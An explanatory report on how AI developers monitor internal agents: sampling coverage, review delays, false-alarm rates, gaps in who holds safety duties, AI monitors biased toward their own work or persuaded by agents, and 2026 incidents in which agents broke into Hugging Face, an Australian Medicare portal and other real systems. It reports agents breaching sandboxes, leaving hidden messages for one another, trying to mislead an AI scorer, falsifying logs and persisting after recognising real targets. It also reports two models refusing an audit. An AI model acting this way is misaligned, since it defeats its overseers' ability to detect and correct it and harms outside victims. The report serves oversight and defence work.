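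The incidents that reviewers see depend on the developer's main concerns. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster by accident. Anthropic's monitor flagged both incidents, but a filter removed them before they reached reviewers, probably because it mainly selected behaviour that might lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic said it would have liked its reviewers to see such cases.

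### How much the monitor sees

*Coverage* is the share of agent activity that a monitor sees. Carlucci and colleagues report that OpenAI puts its coverage of internal coding agents at about 99.9%. If the agents ran a million sessions a day, about 1,000 of them would still go unmonitored.

In April, Anthropic's monitors read everything from some sources and samples from others. One read only what the model wrote, while the other also read the prompt, meaning the instructions and material the model was responding to.

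| Kind of internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it reads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs with written reasoning, from the most common agent programs | Output only | All |
| Other outputs with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Actions taken through the most common agent programs | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
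| All traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02% |

The monitor that read prompts also checked everything the output-only monitor flagged. Most sessions contain many actions, so sampling a quarter of the actions still covered most of the prompts from the common agent programs.

A developer that monitors a small sample of its agents' sessions can find habits, such as cutting corners, but could easily miss a single act, such as a theft. If a monitor reads 0.2% of sessions, it has a 1 in 500 chance of reading the one session in which an agent does something harmful. If agents do the same thing in 1,000 sessions, the chance that it reads at least one of them is about 86%.

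An organisation may discover unmonitored agents only after they do damage. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from the security blog ai.rud.is, describes a case in which an employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start helper agents without the usual permission checks, and one of the helpers deleted a large number of jobs. People noticed the missing jobs and then discovered the agents. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

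Later that month, Anthropic announced that it had extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its most capable agents. The company also says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

Outsiders still can't work out what fraction of its internal agent activity each developer monitors. In their study of embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues note that developers don't disclose this figure, although OpenAI gives one for its coding agents. The fraction can't be calculated from Anthropic's sampling rates without also knowing how much traffic falls into each category. A developer could read every session from its coding assistant and still miss most of what its agents do if most of them run elsewhere.

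### Reading afterwards or blocking beforehand

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe this monitoring as *offline*, meaning that the monitor reads a record after the agent has acted. Carlucci and colleagues discuss a delay of about 30 minutes between the end of an interaction and its review. An agent that runs a command every ten seconds would run another 180 commands in that time. Early mistakes could go unreviewed for longer, because Anthropic's staff often give Mythos Preview tasks that last hours or a whole day. If a monitor reads an eight-hour session only when it ends, it reviews a mistake from the first minute about eight hours after it happened.

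The delay matters most when nobody can undo the action. Staff can restore a deleted file from a backup, but they can't take back customer records once these have been sent to an outsider. Anthropic argues that many paths to catastrophe involve actions that it would probably detect through its monitors and could reverse. It adds that some harmful actions would do little damage compared with the value of learning that a model misbehaves.

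Carlucci and colleagues also examine how an order to shut down an agent could come too late. The warning may sit in a queue, or staff may see it at once but wait an afternoon for a manager's approval, a delay that a faster monitor wouldn't shorten. In either case, automated systems may already be using the agent's code by the time the order is given.

The same timing problem affects code review. Developers normally require a person to approve an agent's changes before they are merged into the shared code, but the reviewer may approve them before the monitor's verdict on the session arrives.

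Other safeguards apply before the agent acts. In the imaginary company, a person usually has to approve any command that isn't on a list of permitted ones. Some agents also work in a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment that makes certain actions impossible. Anthropic added a check in August 2026, after its models had gained access to real computer systems during security tests. It built a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into categories, to recognise attempts to break out of a test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has put a similar classifier into its riskier training environments.

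Blocking an agent's actions is more disruptive than reviewing them afterwards. A mistaken flag on a finished session takes a reviewer a few minutes to check, but a mistaken block stops an engineer's work and may lead her to look for a way to switch the safeguard off. It therefore makes sense to block a narrow range of dangerous actions and review everything else later.

### A thousand false alarms a day

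Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when misconduct is rare. Suppose a developer's agents run 1,000,000 sessions a day, ten of which are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones will flag nine harmful sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 112 is correct.

At ten minutes each, reading the 1,009 flags would take about 168 hours a day. That would require 21 people working eight-hour shifts, or about 30 if they take weekends off. Ten minutes may also be too short to read a session in which an agent worked all day.

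| Harmless sessions wrongly flagged | Flags a day | Real flags | Reviewers needed each day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 109 | 1 in 12 | 2 to 3 |
| 0.1% | 1,009 | 1 in 112 | 21 |
| 1% | 10,009 | 1 in 1,112 | 209 |

A monitor that caught all ten harmful sessions would add one correct flag a day and hardly change the workload. Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth of its current level would remove about 900 flags. But developers usually reduce false alarms by raising the monitor's threshold for flagging a session, which also makes it miss more harmful sessions.

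Anthropic's monitors flagged between 0.3% and 1.2% of ordinary internal traffic. Some of those flags were probably correct, and the figures may count single exchanges instead of whole sessions, but the bottom row of the table still seems realistic for a monitor without a filter. If a filter discarded 95% of the 10,009 daily flags, about 500 a day would remain, or 3,500 a week. A team that read 50 cases a week would see one in 70 of them, so the usefulness of its review would depend almost entirely on how well the software chose those 50.

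The same arithmetic can make test results misleading. If a developer tests this monitor on records of which half are harmful, 99.9% of its flags will be correct. In actual use, where one session in 100,000 is harmful, fewer than 1% of its flags will be correct. The monitor is equally good in both cases, but a reviewer who has seen only the test results will expect most of her alerts to be real.

### Duties without a named holder

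Somebody has to decide how many reviewers to hire, what the filter discards and when an alert justifies shutting down a model. Carlucci and colleagues found that public documents often don't say who. They used three methods that engineers developed for complex systems such as aircraft and chemical plants, where accidents can happen even though every part works as designed:

- *Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis* treats published policies as the early design of a system and looks for missing pieces, such as an instruction that nobody has the job of giving.
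- *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* takes each instruction, such as an order to stop an agent, and asks what happens if it comes too late, comes when it shouldn't or never comes.
- The *Functional Resonance Analysis Method* asks how safeguards could weaken while everyone does their job acceptably.

For the first analysis, the researchers drew up a table of 21 relationships, recording who controls what and how that person or program learns whether the control is working. They left a space empty where the policies and laws didn't name anyone. They found about 50 points where the public description was incomplete or inconsistent. The documents were fairly detailed about monitors, sandboxes and code review, but much less detailed about the people who set the rules.

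Four duties had no named holder in the documents: maintaining the rules on what a model may access, assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them each quarter, pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it falls, and reporting incidents to the regulator. California law requires the risk assessments and quarterly summaries, so one would expect outsiders to be able to find out who prepares them.

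The documents didn't specify who wrote the rules for four other safeguards: the controls on access to sensitive systems, the list of commands an agent may run without approval, the automatic tests of security-related code, and the limits of the sandbox. Suppose a team gets permission for its agents to use one more website during a project. If no one has the job of reviewing the whole list of permitted websites, the permission may outlast the project by years. A code reviewer wouldn't notice, because she sees only one change at a time.

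The documents also named a senior safety officer who can allow staff to use a model temporarily before a full audit, but nobody with the matching power to narrow its use. The researchers' table does give the same officer decisions that can restrict how widely the company uses its models, so this gap may be smaller than it appears. The table doesn't name anyone who can pause a model already in use. That could matter if a security officer believes an alert but doesn't know whether she may stop a model that several teams are using.

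These gaps in the public record don't prove that there are gaps in practice. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have assigned every one of these duties without announcing it, and that other analysts could have drawn the table differently. They used AI models to suggest possible failures and checked the suggestions themselves, so they offer their results as candidates for a company to compare with what its staff actually do.

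### What wears a reviewer down

The third analysis covers safeguards that weaken while everyone does their job, and is mostly about small, sensible decisions. Managers grant exceptions, remove alerts that have never found anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while agents write more code. They make all these decisions under the same pressure to work faster, so the safeguards tend to weaken at the same time. A reviewer who had 20 minutes for each change may have ten a year later, though nobody decided to halve the time.

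A new model can also make the safeguards out of date immediately. Staff set the monitor's thresholds to suit the old model's behaviour, but the new model behaves differently and may be more capable. Carlucci and colleagues suggest this could happen if staff start using a model before anyone has finished testing it or updated the monitors.

Reviewers also depend on information from the agent. An agent usually submits its code with an explanation, which the reviewer reads before the code or alongside it. She therefore tends to check whether the code fits the explanation instead of working out for herself what the code does. Carlucci and colleagues expect this to affect careful reviewers as well as hurried ones. Over months, agents may also write many of the tests and documents that reviewers use to judge what is normal. If the agents share a mistaken assumption, the tests will contain it too.

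Carlucci and colleagues derived these patterns from documents, without watching anyone work, but Anthropic has reported a failure of human review in practice. It trains models in *environments*, practice tasks with automatic scoring, and some have faults that reward a model for cheating. A monitor flags suspicious environments, and a person decides what to do about each one. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems. It also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

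Anthropic doesn't say how often reviewers dismissed correct flags. The reviewers were judging faulty exercises rather than misconduct by agents, but a security team reading agents' records could easily make the same mistake. Anthropic's remedy is to tighten the criteria for dismissing a flag, which should save some correct flags but also means more work on false ones.

A company can report that people review its agents' work even if they spend only a minute on each change. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) ask developers for specifics: the proportion of changes to their most capable models' training that human experts review, the review methods, and how long agents usually work without human direction. Developers may resist because a low proportion could attract regulators' attention. The researchers propose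 publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details only to regulators or trusted outsiders. They accept that this wouldn't protect a company from a regulator that objects to what it reads, but they think the company is better off learning of the objection early.

### Testing the whole pipeline

Developers test their monitors by planting *synthetic attacks*, which are invented records of an agent doing something harmful. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, concludes that outsiders can't judge from the published results how well the monitoring works.

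Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks. But the filter may then discard the flag, and GovAI points out that Anthropic doesn't report how many attacks reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every record that employees had flagged independently. If employees notice only the obvious cases, though, the monitor could flag all of those and still miss every subtle one.

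GovAI recommends that companies report four figures: the share of model output they monitor for each kind of use, the share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer, the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. Its fifth recommendation is that the synthetic attacks resemble what a real disloyal model might do, because the figures would otherwise be of little use.

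The shares matter because they multiply across the stages. Suppose the monitor covers 80% of sessions and flags 90% of the harmful ones it reads, the filter keeps 80% of those flags, and reviewers escalate 90% of what they see. The company would then act on only about half of the harmful sessions (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.52). If it published only the monitor's 90%, readers would think the system works much better than it does.

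Anthropic has tested its filter once, by inserting five records from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, and the filter passed on four. With five cases, the true share of such records that the filter passes on could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 99%. Anthropic also said that it regularly changes the filter without measuring how the changes affect the number of real cases it passes on.

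Its results also give some support to GovAI's concern about realism. The monitor that reads prompts flagged every record in one set of synthetic attacks, but only five of seven records of real internal sessions that involved reckless behaviour or security risks. Seven records are too few to show that the synthetic attacks were easier to detect.

As far as GovAI knew, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about their offline monitoring. In June 2026, Google DeepMind published a roadmap for monitoring its own agents (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026, *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*). Companies that publish nothing may monitor their agents equally well, but outsiders have even less evidence to judge them by.

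Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. Anthropic removed the details of known weaknesses from the public version of its report, partly because future models might learn about them from their training data. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that developers publish totals or redacted figures and give the full data in confidence to a designated auditor, such as a government institute. An outsider could then check the figures without the weaknesses being revealed to the agents.

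### What a bank or a hospital can afford

AI developers own the models they use as monitors, and some employ researchers who specialise in watching AI agents. Most employers lack these advantages, so a bank or a hospital has to buy most of this or do without it. Meanwhile, the agents they can buy are able to do more. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the share of agents' tools that take direct action, such as editing files or moving money, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

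In one example, a bank uses agents to take on new clients. The agents verify identities, fetch credit histories and look for compliance risks. Storing and processing every step would be impractically expensive, and some of the records are held by other companies that don't share them. Even a very good AI monitor can't check steps the bank has no record of.

Checking each step in real time takes even more computing. Anthropic's classifiers for catching forbidden outputs once added 23% to the computing needed to run a model. Anthropic reduced this to about 1% by running a simple check on everything and a more intensive analysis only on the small share that looked risky. A bank could copy the idea, but Srikumar and Nguyen say most companies haven't made the engineering investment it needs.

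Companies' experience with computer security suggests that the human reviewers will also be a problem. Srikumar and Nguyen describe analysts who face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and who routinely miss important ones. They cite a figure that 71% of these analysts suffer from burnout. Reviewing the bank's agents also takes specialist knowledge. If an agent turns down a client, the reviewer has to decide whether it made a defensible judgement or discriminated against the client, and someone trained only to sort security alerts may not be able to tell.

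Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring agents according to the harm they could do. An agent that summarises meetings needs much less monitoring than one that runs compliance checks on loans. They complain that companies currently choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets, and compare this to a hospital choosing which patients to monitor by the price of the sensors. The approach depends on somebody classifying the agents correctly and noticing when an agent's permissions change, for example when the one that summarises meetings is also allowed to send emails.

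Other organisations may have enough staff to read the flags. Suppose a bank's agents run 200,000 sessions a day and a hospital's run 10,000, with the same rates of harm and error as in the developer's case. The bank would get about 200 flags a day, which is work for four or five people. The hospital would get about ten, which would take less than two hours to read. But the hospital's monitor would catch a harmful session only about once every eleven days, so the person reading the flags, who would probably also have another job, would dismiss more than 100 false alarms for each real one.

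The hospital might do better to have a person check its most dangerous work before it takes effect. If 300 of the 10,000 sessions propose a drug dose, a pharmacist who spends two minutes on each would need ten hours a day, so the hospital would need slightly more than one extra pharmacist. It could then leave letters and meeting notes to the AI monitor.

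## AI models as monitors of other AI models

A hospital that leaves the checking of its agents' letters to an AI monitor needs that monitor to be independent of the agents, and it may not be. The monitor could favour its own work or a related model's, accept an agent's explanation too readily, or deliberately shield the agent. Researchers have measured favouritism fairly carefully, but there is less evidence on whether monitors accept explanations too readily and hardly any on deliberate shielding.

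### Favouring its own work

In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues showed that OpenAI's GPT-4 could recognise its own writing, and linked this ability to a preference for that writing. A strong model may prefer its own answer without bias, because the answer is better. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, therefore kept the work the same and changed only how it reached the model judging it.

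The experiment covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In some trials, a piece of code appeared in a new conversation, as if a user had pasted it in. In others, the code appeared as the model's own previous reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In a third type of trial, the model wrote the code and rated it in a single reply.

In one test, GPT-5 rated patches it had written, which are small changes meant to fix a fault in a program. Automatic checks showed which patches worked. In a new conversation, GPT-5 gave a randomly chosen working patch a higher mark than a randomly chosen broken one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when it was asked one turn after writing the patches, and to 89% when it rated them in the same reply. It mostly went wrong by giving broken patches higher marks.

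Another test used code containing notes that asked for insecure shortcuts. The researchers kept only the cases in which the model had followed the notes, then asked it whether to approve the resulting patch. In one setting, it was five times as likely to approve the insecure patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large increases in the rating were five to ten times rarer than large drops like this.

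Simply telling a model that it had written the code usually moved the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. The bias came from the layout of the conversation, and letting the model reason more didn't consistently reduce it. In the coding tests, the bias was much weaker when a model judged another model's code, even in the same layout.

Planted tests can miss this problem if they use only another model's work. Claude Sonnet 4 could tell GPT-5's working patches from its broken ones 99% of the time, even when the conversation presented them as Claude's own. A developer that ran only such tests could conclude that presenting work as the monitor's own was harmless, then get worse results when the monitor checked work it had actually produced. Some of the planted violations should therefore come from the model that will do the monitoring.

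The tasks were short, and the newest models tested date from 2025, so the size of the bias in today's agents is uncertain. The pipelines in the previous section read a finished record, apparently in a separate conversation, which should remove most of the bias. Coding agents that review their own changes before submitting them are more likely to show it.

It is less clear whether a monitor is more lenient towards a different model from the same company. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, list this as a question they have only begun to study. Their pilot measured how accurately AI auditors, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, judged records of agents' work that people had already checked for misconduct. With the threshold set to flag 5% of records without misconduct, the best auditors caught nearly all the *reward hacking* (cheating on the scoring of a task)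 and about 80% of the *sandbagging* (an agent hiding what it can do).

Hall and Thompson think such auditors are useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but not where a company has to catch nearly every case. Two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to do the audit. Different instructions might have got them to do it, but a company that buys a monitor should check that it will do the work.

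### Accepting the agent's explanation

In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, published on Strange Loop Canon, Rohit Krishnan describes his informal study of whether an AI auditor becomes more lenient after asking the model it audits about a problem. One AI model, the actor, made a decision and supplied evidence for it. Another model, the auditor, judged whether the evidence satisfied a written policy. Krishnan built 150 cases about purchasing, access to systems and disclosures about AI models. The evidence always fell slightly short of the policy, so "compliant" was always the wrong verdict.

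In one case, the actor wanted to release an AI model that had passed its overall test but did badly at helping small businesses. The policy treated this as a problem unless the company had disclosed it or had an approved remedy. The auditor noticed the gap. The actor offered no new evidence but replied that releasing the model with a disclosure would be reasonable, and that the company could do more testing later. An auditor that received a reply like this changed its verdict to compliant about one time in eight, sometimes with caveats.

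| Arrangement | Wrong approvals |
| --- | --- |
| The actor could not reply | 0 of 25 cases |
| The actor could reply | 12% changed to a wrong approval after the reply |
| The actor could reply, and the auditor had a reminder to stay independent | 4% changed to a wrong approval after the reply |

With the reminder, all the remaining errors were in the cases about AI models, especially when the actor could read the auditor's full reasoning and so address its exact objection.

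Krishnan doesn't name the models, and the sample is small. An auditor that wrongly approved 12% of cases without hearing any reply would still make no mistakes in 25 cases about one time in 25. The study also had no cases where the actor was right, so it can't show how often a reply would have corrected an auditor that was too suspicious, which is the main reason for allowing replies.

In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes how three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack. They used AI models to read about 1,300 records of agents' sessions, many of them extremely long, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits. Hall and Thompson quote METR's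 warning that one of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, often "uncritically" adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing.

*Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an AI analyst that failed to clearly identify an agent's use of stolen credentials as malicious. A second AI analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the agent had "approval from the board", but this board was the unauthorised message board where the agents were planning the attack.

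METR didn't measure how often its analysts were too charitable. The security test had used several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, so the analyst may have been reading the work of copies of itself. The investigation can't show whether the analyst was too charitable because it accepted the agents' account or because it favoured work from its own model.

### Shielding the agent on purpose

An AI monitor could also recognise misconduct and decide to hide it, like the supervisor who takes £5 from the cashier. AI researchers have suggested that copies of a model might do this without payment if they had a common aim that their developer didn't share. Each copy would keep quiet about whatever it took to be another copy's work. This remains a hypothesis. Neither Khullar and colleagues' experiment nor Krishnan's was designed to detect such behaviour, and METR acknowledged that its investigation had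 no reliable protection against analysts that were deceiving it.

The Hugging Face attack shows that agents can cooperate without a bribe. METR found that some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. They also looked for ways to mislead an AI scorer that they expected to read the records of their work, though as far as METR knows, OpenAI had never set one up. The agents were willing to deceive a monitor, but the attack doesn't show whether they would have succeeded or whether a monitor would have helped them.

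A monitor's leniency doesn't prove that it is colluding. Khullar and colleagues point out that their models' behaviour looked like collusion, although the models were very unlikely to be scheming. A company also can't assume that a monitor is reliable just because it isn't colluding.

The bias Khullar and colleagues measured largely disappears in a new conversation. This suggests the monitor was not trying to protect its copies, since it could still do so there if it recognised their work. However, a monitor with that aim might behave well if it recognised the test.

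### What independence costs

The easiest remedy is to start a new conversation for the monitor, though this takes more computing. Within a conversation, a model can store its processing of earlier text and reuse it to answer a follow-up question. If an agent's session runs to 100,000 words, a 50-word follow-up adds 50 words to process, but a monitor in a new conversation may have to process all 100,000 again.

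A company can also use a monitor from another developer. This should reduce favouritism, though models trained on similar material may still miss the same problems. An AI developer that did this would have to show a competitor its private code and its unreleased model's work. The competitor's model might also be less capable than the agent it was watching. If it refused to do an audit, as Anthropic's two models did, the developer couldn't retrain it.

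Using several monitors helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose three monitors each catch 80% of harmful sessions and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, about the rates that Hall and Thompson's best auditors achieved on sandbagging. If their errors are independent, the result depends on how many of them must agree:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged |
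| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one monitor flags the session | 99% | 14% |
| At least two flag it | 90% | 0.7% |
| All three flag it | 51% | 0.01% |

Requiring two of the three looks excellent and uses about three times as much computing. But if the monitors are copies that always make the same mistakes, every row becomes 80% and 5%, and the two extra monitors add nothing. Real monitors will be somewhere in between. They should also reach their verdicts separately, since METR's second analyst read the first one's finding and weakened it.

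An organisation can also show the monitor what the agent did but not the agent's account of it. For example, the monitor would see that the agent copied a customer list, but not the agent's explanation of why this was necessary. The agent would have less opportunity to persuade the monitor, but the monitor would also flag more innocent acts that the agent could have explained in a sentence.

A monitor that doesn't see an agent's written reasoning could miss some misconduct, because agents sometimes reveal it there. Cadena 3's *¿La solución para agentes de IA rebeldes?* reports the view of Zack Korman, who runs a monitoring company, that this reasoning is usually the clearest sign of a problem. The reasoning may become harder to get. The article says that a new technique in GPT-6 Astra bypasses it, and that AI companies' efforts to stop others from copying their models can keep it from customers.

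A company could have the monitor judge the actions first and then read the explanation. Krishnan suggests a rule for the second step. If the monitor objected that something lacked support, it could withdraw the objection only after receiving new evidence or openly explaining why the missing point wasn't necessary. He admits the rule is very strict. Sometimes a good argument about old facts ought to change an auditor's mind, and the rule's author would have to decide in advance what counts as new evidence.

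### AI monitors or plain logs

By September 2026, some people were arguing that companies should rely less on AI monitors. Ordinary code can enforce fixed rules, such as "no agent may connect to an address outside this list". An agent can't use persuasion to get past such a rule, and the rule applies equally to every copy of every model.

According to Cadena 3, the technology blogger Simon Willison warned that a malicious agent may try to trick an AI that it suspects is watching it. He would rather have detailed logs of exactly what an agent does, and process them with conventional tools. Inc. Russia reports that he means logs of network activity, the traffic between an agent's computer and others. Willison thinks OpenAI and Anthropic should both have watched this traffic more closely. Avery Pennarun, who runs the networking company Tailscale, says little of this is new, since security teams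 have monitored networks for decades.

The main argument for AI monitors is that agents produce more data than people can review. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research who did most of the analysis of the agents' records in the METR investigation, wrote that there was too much data to understand what had happened without relying heavily on AI tools. Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) makes a similar argument for companies that run hundreds of agents, where nobody can check every line of code by hand. Apollo has a financial interest in this argument because it sells an AI monitor.

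Apollo's product checks an agent's actions before they take effect, and sends suspicious ones to a stronger or more specialised monitor. That monitor can ask a person for approval, or block the action and tell the agent why. An honest agent can then correct its mistake. But the worst results in Krishnan's study came when the actor could see the auditor's reasoning, so giving the agent only a brief reason may be safer.

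Willison's approach would have suited the Hugging Face attack, in which agents reached a company they had no permission to touch. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* also says that known methods of control would have prevented the attack, but that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem that will need more research. Another advantage of network logs kept by separate equipment is that they don't depend on the agents' session records. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the session records it evaluated.

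Fixed rules work less well when a harmful act looks like a permitted one. Chetan Arora, a computer scientist at Monash University, writes in *When AI agents slip the leash* (The Indian Express) that current monitoring is likely to miss slow, undramatic attempts, coordination visible only across a group of agents, agents changing their own logs, and permitted tools being used for unintended purposes. He also suggests flagging any agent that was denied access and then tried another way, which ordinary code could do. But a coding agent that can't open one folder may reasonably look in another, so somebody would have to decide which refusals matter.

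Arora adds that monitoring is limited by how clearly the company has defined what an agent may do. If it hasn't decided which files its billing agent may read, neither a program nor an AI monitor can reliably detect when the agent reads one it shouldn't.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. A network log can show that an agent contacted Hugging Face, but not why hundreds of agents joined in or who was organising them. METR needed to know both, and no one could have read all the messages in six days. A company can use ordinary code to block clear violations and AI monitors for cases that require judgement about meaning. It would still need people to check the monitors, but the fixed limits would still apply if an AI monitor missed something.

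Developers use AI models even in safety evaluations, and staff who rely heavily on AI monitors may lose track of how their own safeguards work. That would make it harder to notice the gradual weakening of safeguards that Carlucci and colleagues describe. If one model writes the monitor's instructions, another summarises its alerts and a third tests it, a security officer could read every summary and still not know why the monitor ignores a certain kind of session. To keep her own judgement in practice, she could read a few complete records each week, including some the monitor didn't flag, and write down her verdict before looking at the monitor's. If each record takes an hour, reading five a week would take up about an eighth of her working time.

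## The incidents of 2026: who noticed, and how late

In 2026, AI agents got into computer systems they had no permission to use, and their developers usually found out late, for various reasons. OpenAI's staff saw several warning signs before its agents attacked Hugging Face, but didn't understand them. Anthropic didn't discover its agents' earliest breaches for about three months. OpenAI also waited four weeks before telling the Australian government about an intrusion it had already recorded.

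### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a test of how well OpenAI's models could break into computers. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and relied on a sealed environment to contain them. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

In May, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Late that month, an internal team saw an agent doing this and also saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool alerted staff to suspicious activity on the research network. The staff on call traced it to the security test and found the message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test.

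On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the software store, and it stopped working. The next day, staff discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. The security tests resumed on 7 July. A day later, agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders of the July response weren't aware of the message board or its significance. Other employees had seen it in May and June, so either they hadn't passed the information on or it hadn't reached the right people. Escalation failed similarly at the FBI, where separate warnings about Hanssen never reached anyone who could put them together.

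From 11 to 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion earlier that week with the help of AI models that sort its security alerts. The company could tell that the attacker was a group of AI agents, but not whose they were. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

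OpenAI's security tool raised another alarm at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, because agents were now attacking the company's own network. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's sensors, which an agent might be able to use to interfere with the tool.

On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), this is how OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) announced its role the next day and said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team had discovered the activity on OpenAI's own network, but needed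 Hugging Face's help to connect it with the attack.

### The Medicare portal

At about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The agent was researching medical spending for OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. After failing to get non-public data from another government institute, it obtained public and non-public files from the Medicare site.

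Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the intrusion at the time. OpenAI found it while looking back over what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and had recorded it internally by 12 August. It told Services Australia on 10 September, in an email to an address where the public can report security flaws.

The email arrived at 2:42 a.m., and the agency's security team found it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. After the weekend, the team confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the site offline that evening. The flaw had stayed open for 88 days after the break-in, five of them after OpenAI's email. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the case on 19 September. A member of a minister's staff had suggested informing the institute early the following week, "as we will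 get asked when they were advised".

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* quotes him saying OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports him saying the investigation would also ask why the government's systems hadn't detected the breach. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

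The break-in happened on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), and OpenAI emailed Services Australia 83 days later, on 10 September. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to notice the break-in and at least 29 more to tell Services Australia. The Australian government took another 14 days to tell the public.

### Anthropic checks its own tests

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases among its own models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and stopped all its security tests the same day. By the next day, it had found that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April.

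Another company, Irregular, supplied the test environment. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Anthropic says checking the connection beforehand, or monitoring the logs during the tests, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It regards the incidents mainly as failures in how the tests were run, but also thinks one of the models should have behaved better.

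In the most serious case, a model attacked a real company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. It made attempts in four separate runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four, its written reasoning showed that it eventually worked out the system was real, but it carried on. An AI monitor reading that reasoning at the time might have caught the attack.

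A second model put a harmful software package on a public website, and 15 real systems ran it. The website's security system removed the package after about an hour, but nobody traced it back to Anthropic. A third model identified its target as real and stopped by itself, but Anthropic didn't find the case until the July review. An easy way for agents to alert staff in such cases would help, though a company couldn't rely on every agent to use it.

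Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. It had reached two of them by then, and neither had noticed the intrusions (also reported in Chan, 2026, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*).

### Detection, understanding and disclosure

The table gives the Medicare dates in Australian time.

| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare | Anthropic's three cases |
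| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents got in | 11 July | 19 June | April onwards |
| The victim noticed | By 16 July | Not before OpenAI's email | Two had not noticed before Anthropic told them |
| The developer connected its agents with the breach | 20 July | By 12 August | 24 July |
| The developer told the victim | 20 July | 10 September | 27 July |
| The public heard | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 24 September, from the Australian government | 30 July, from Anthropic |

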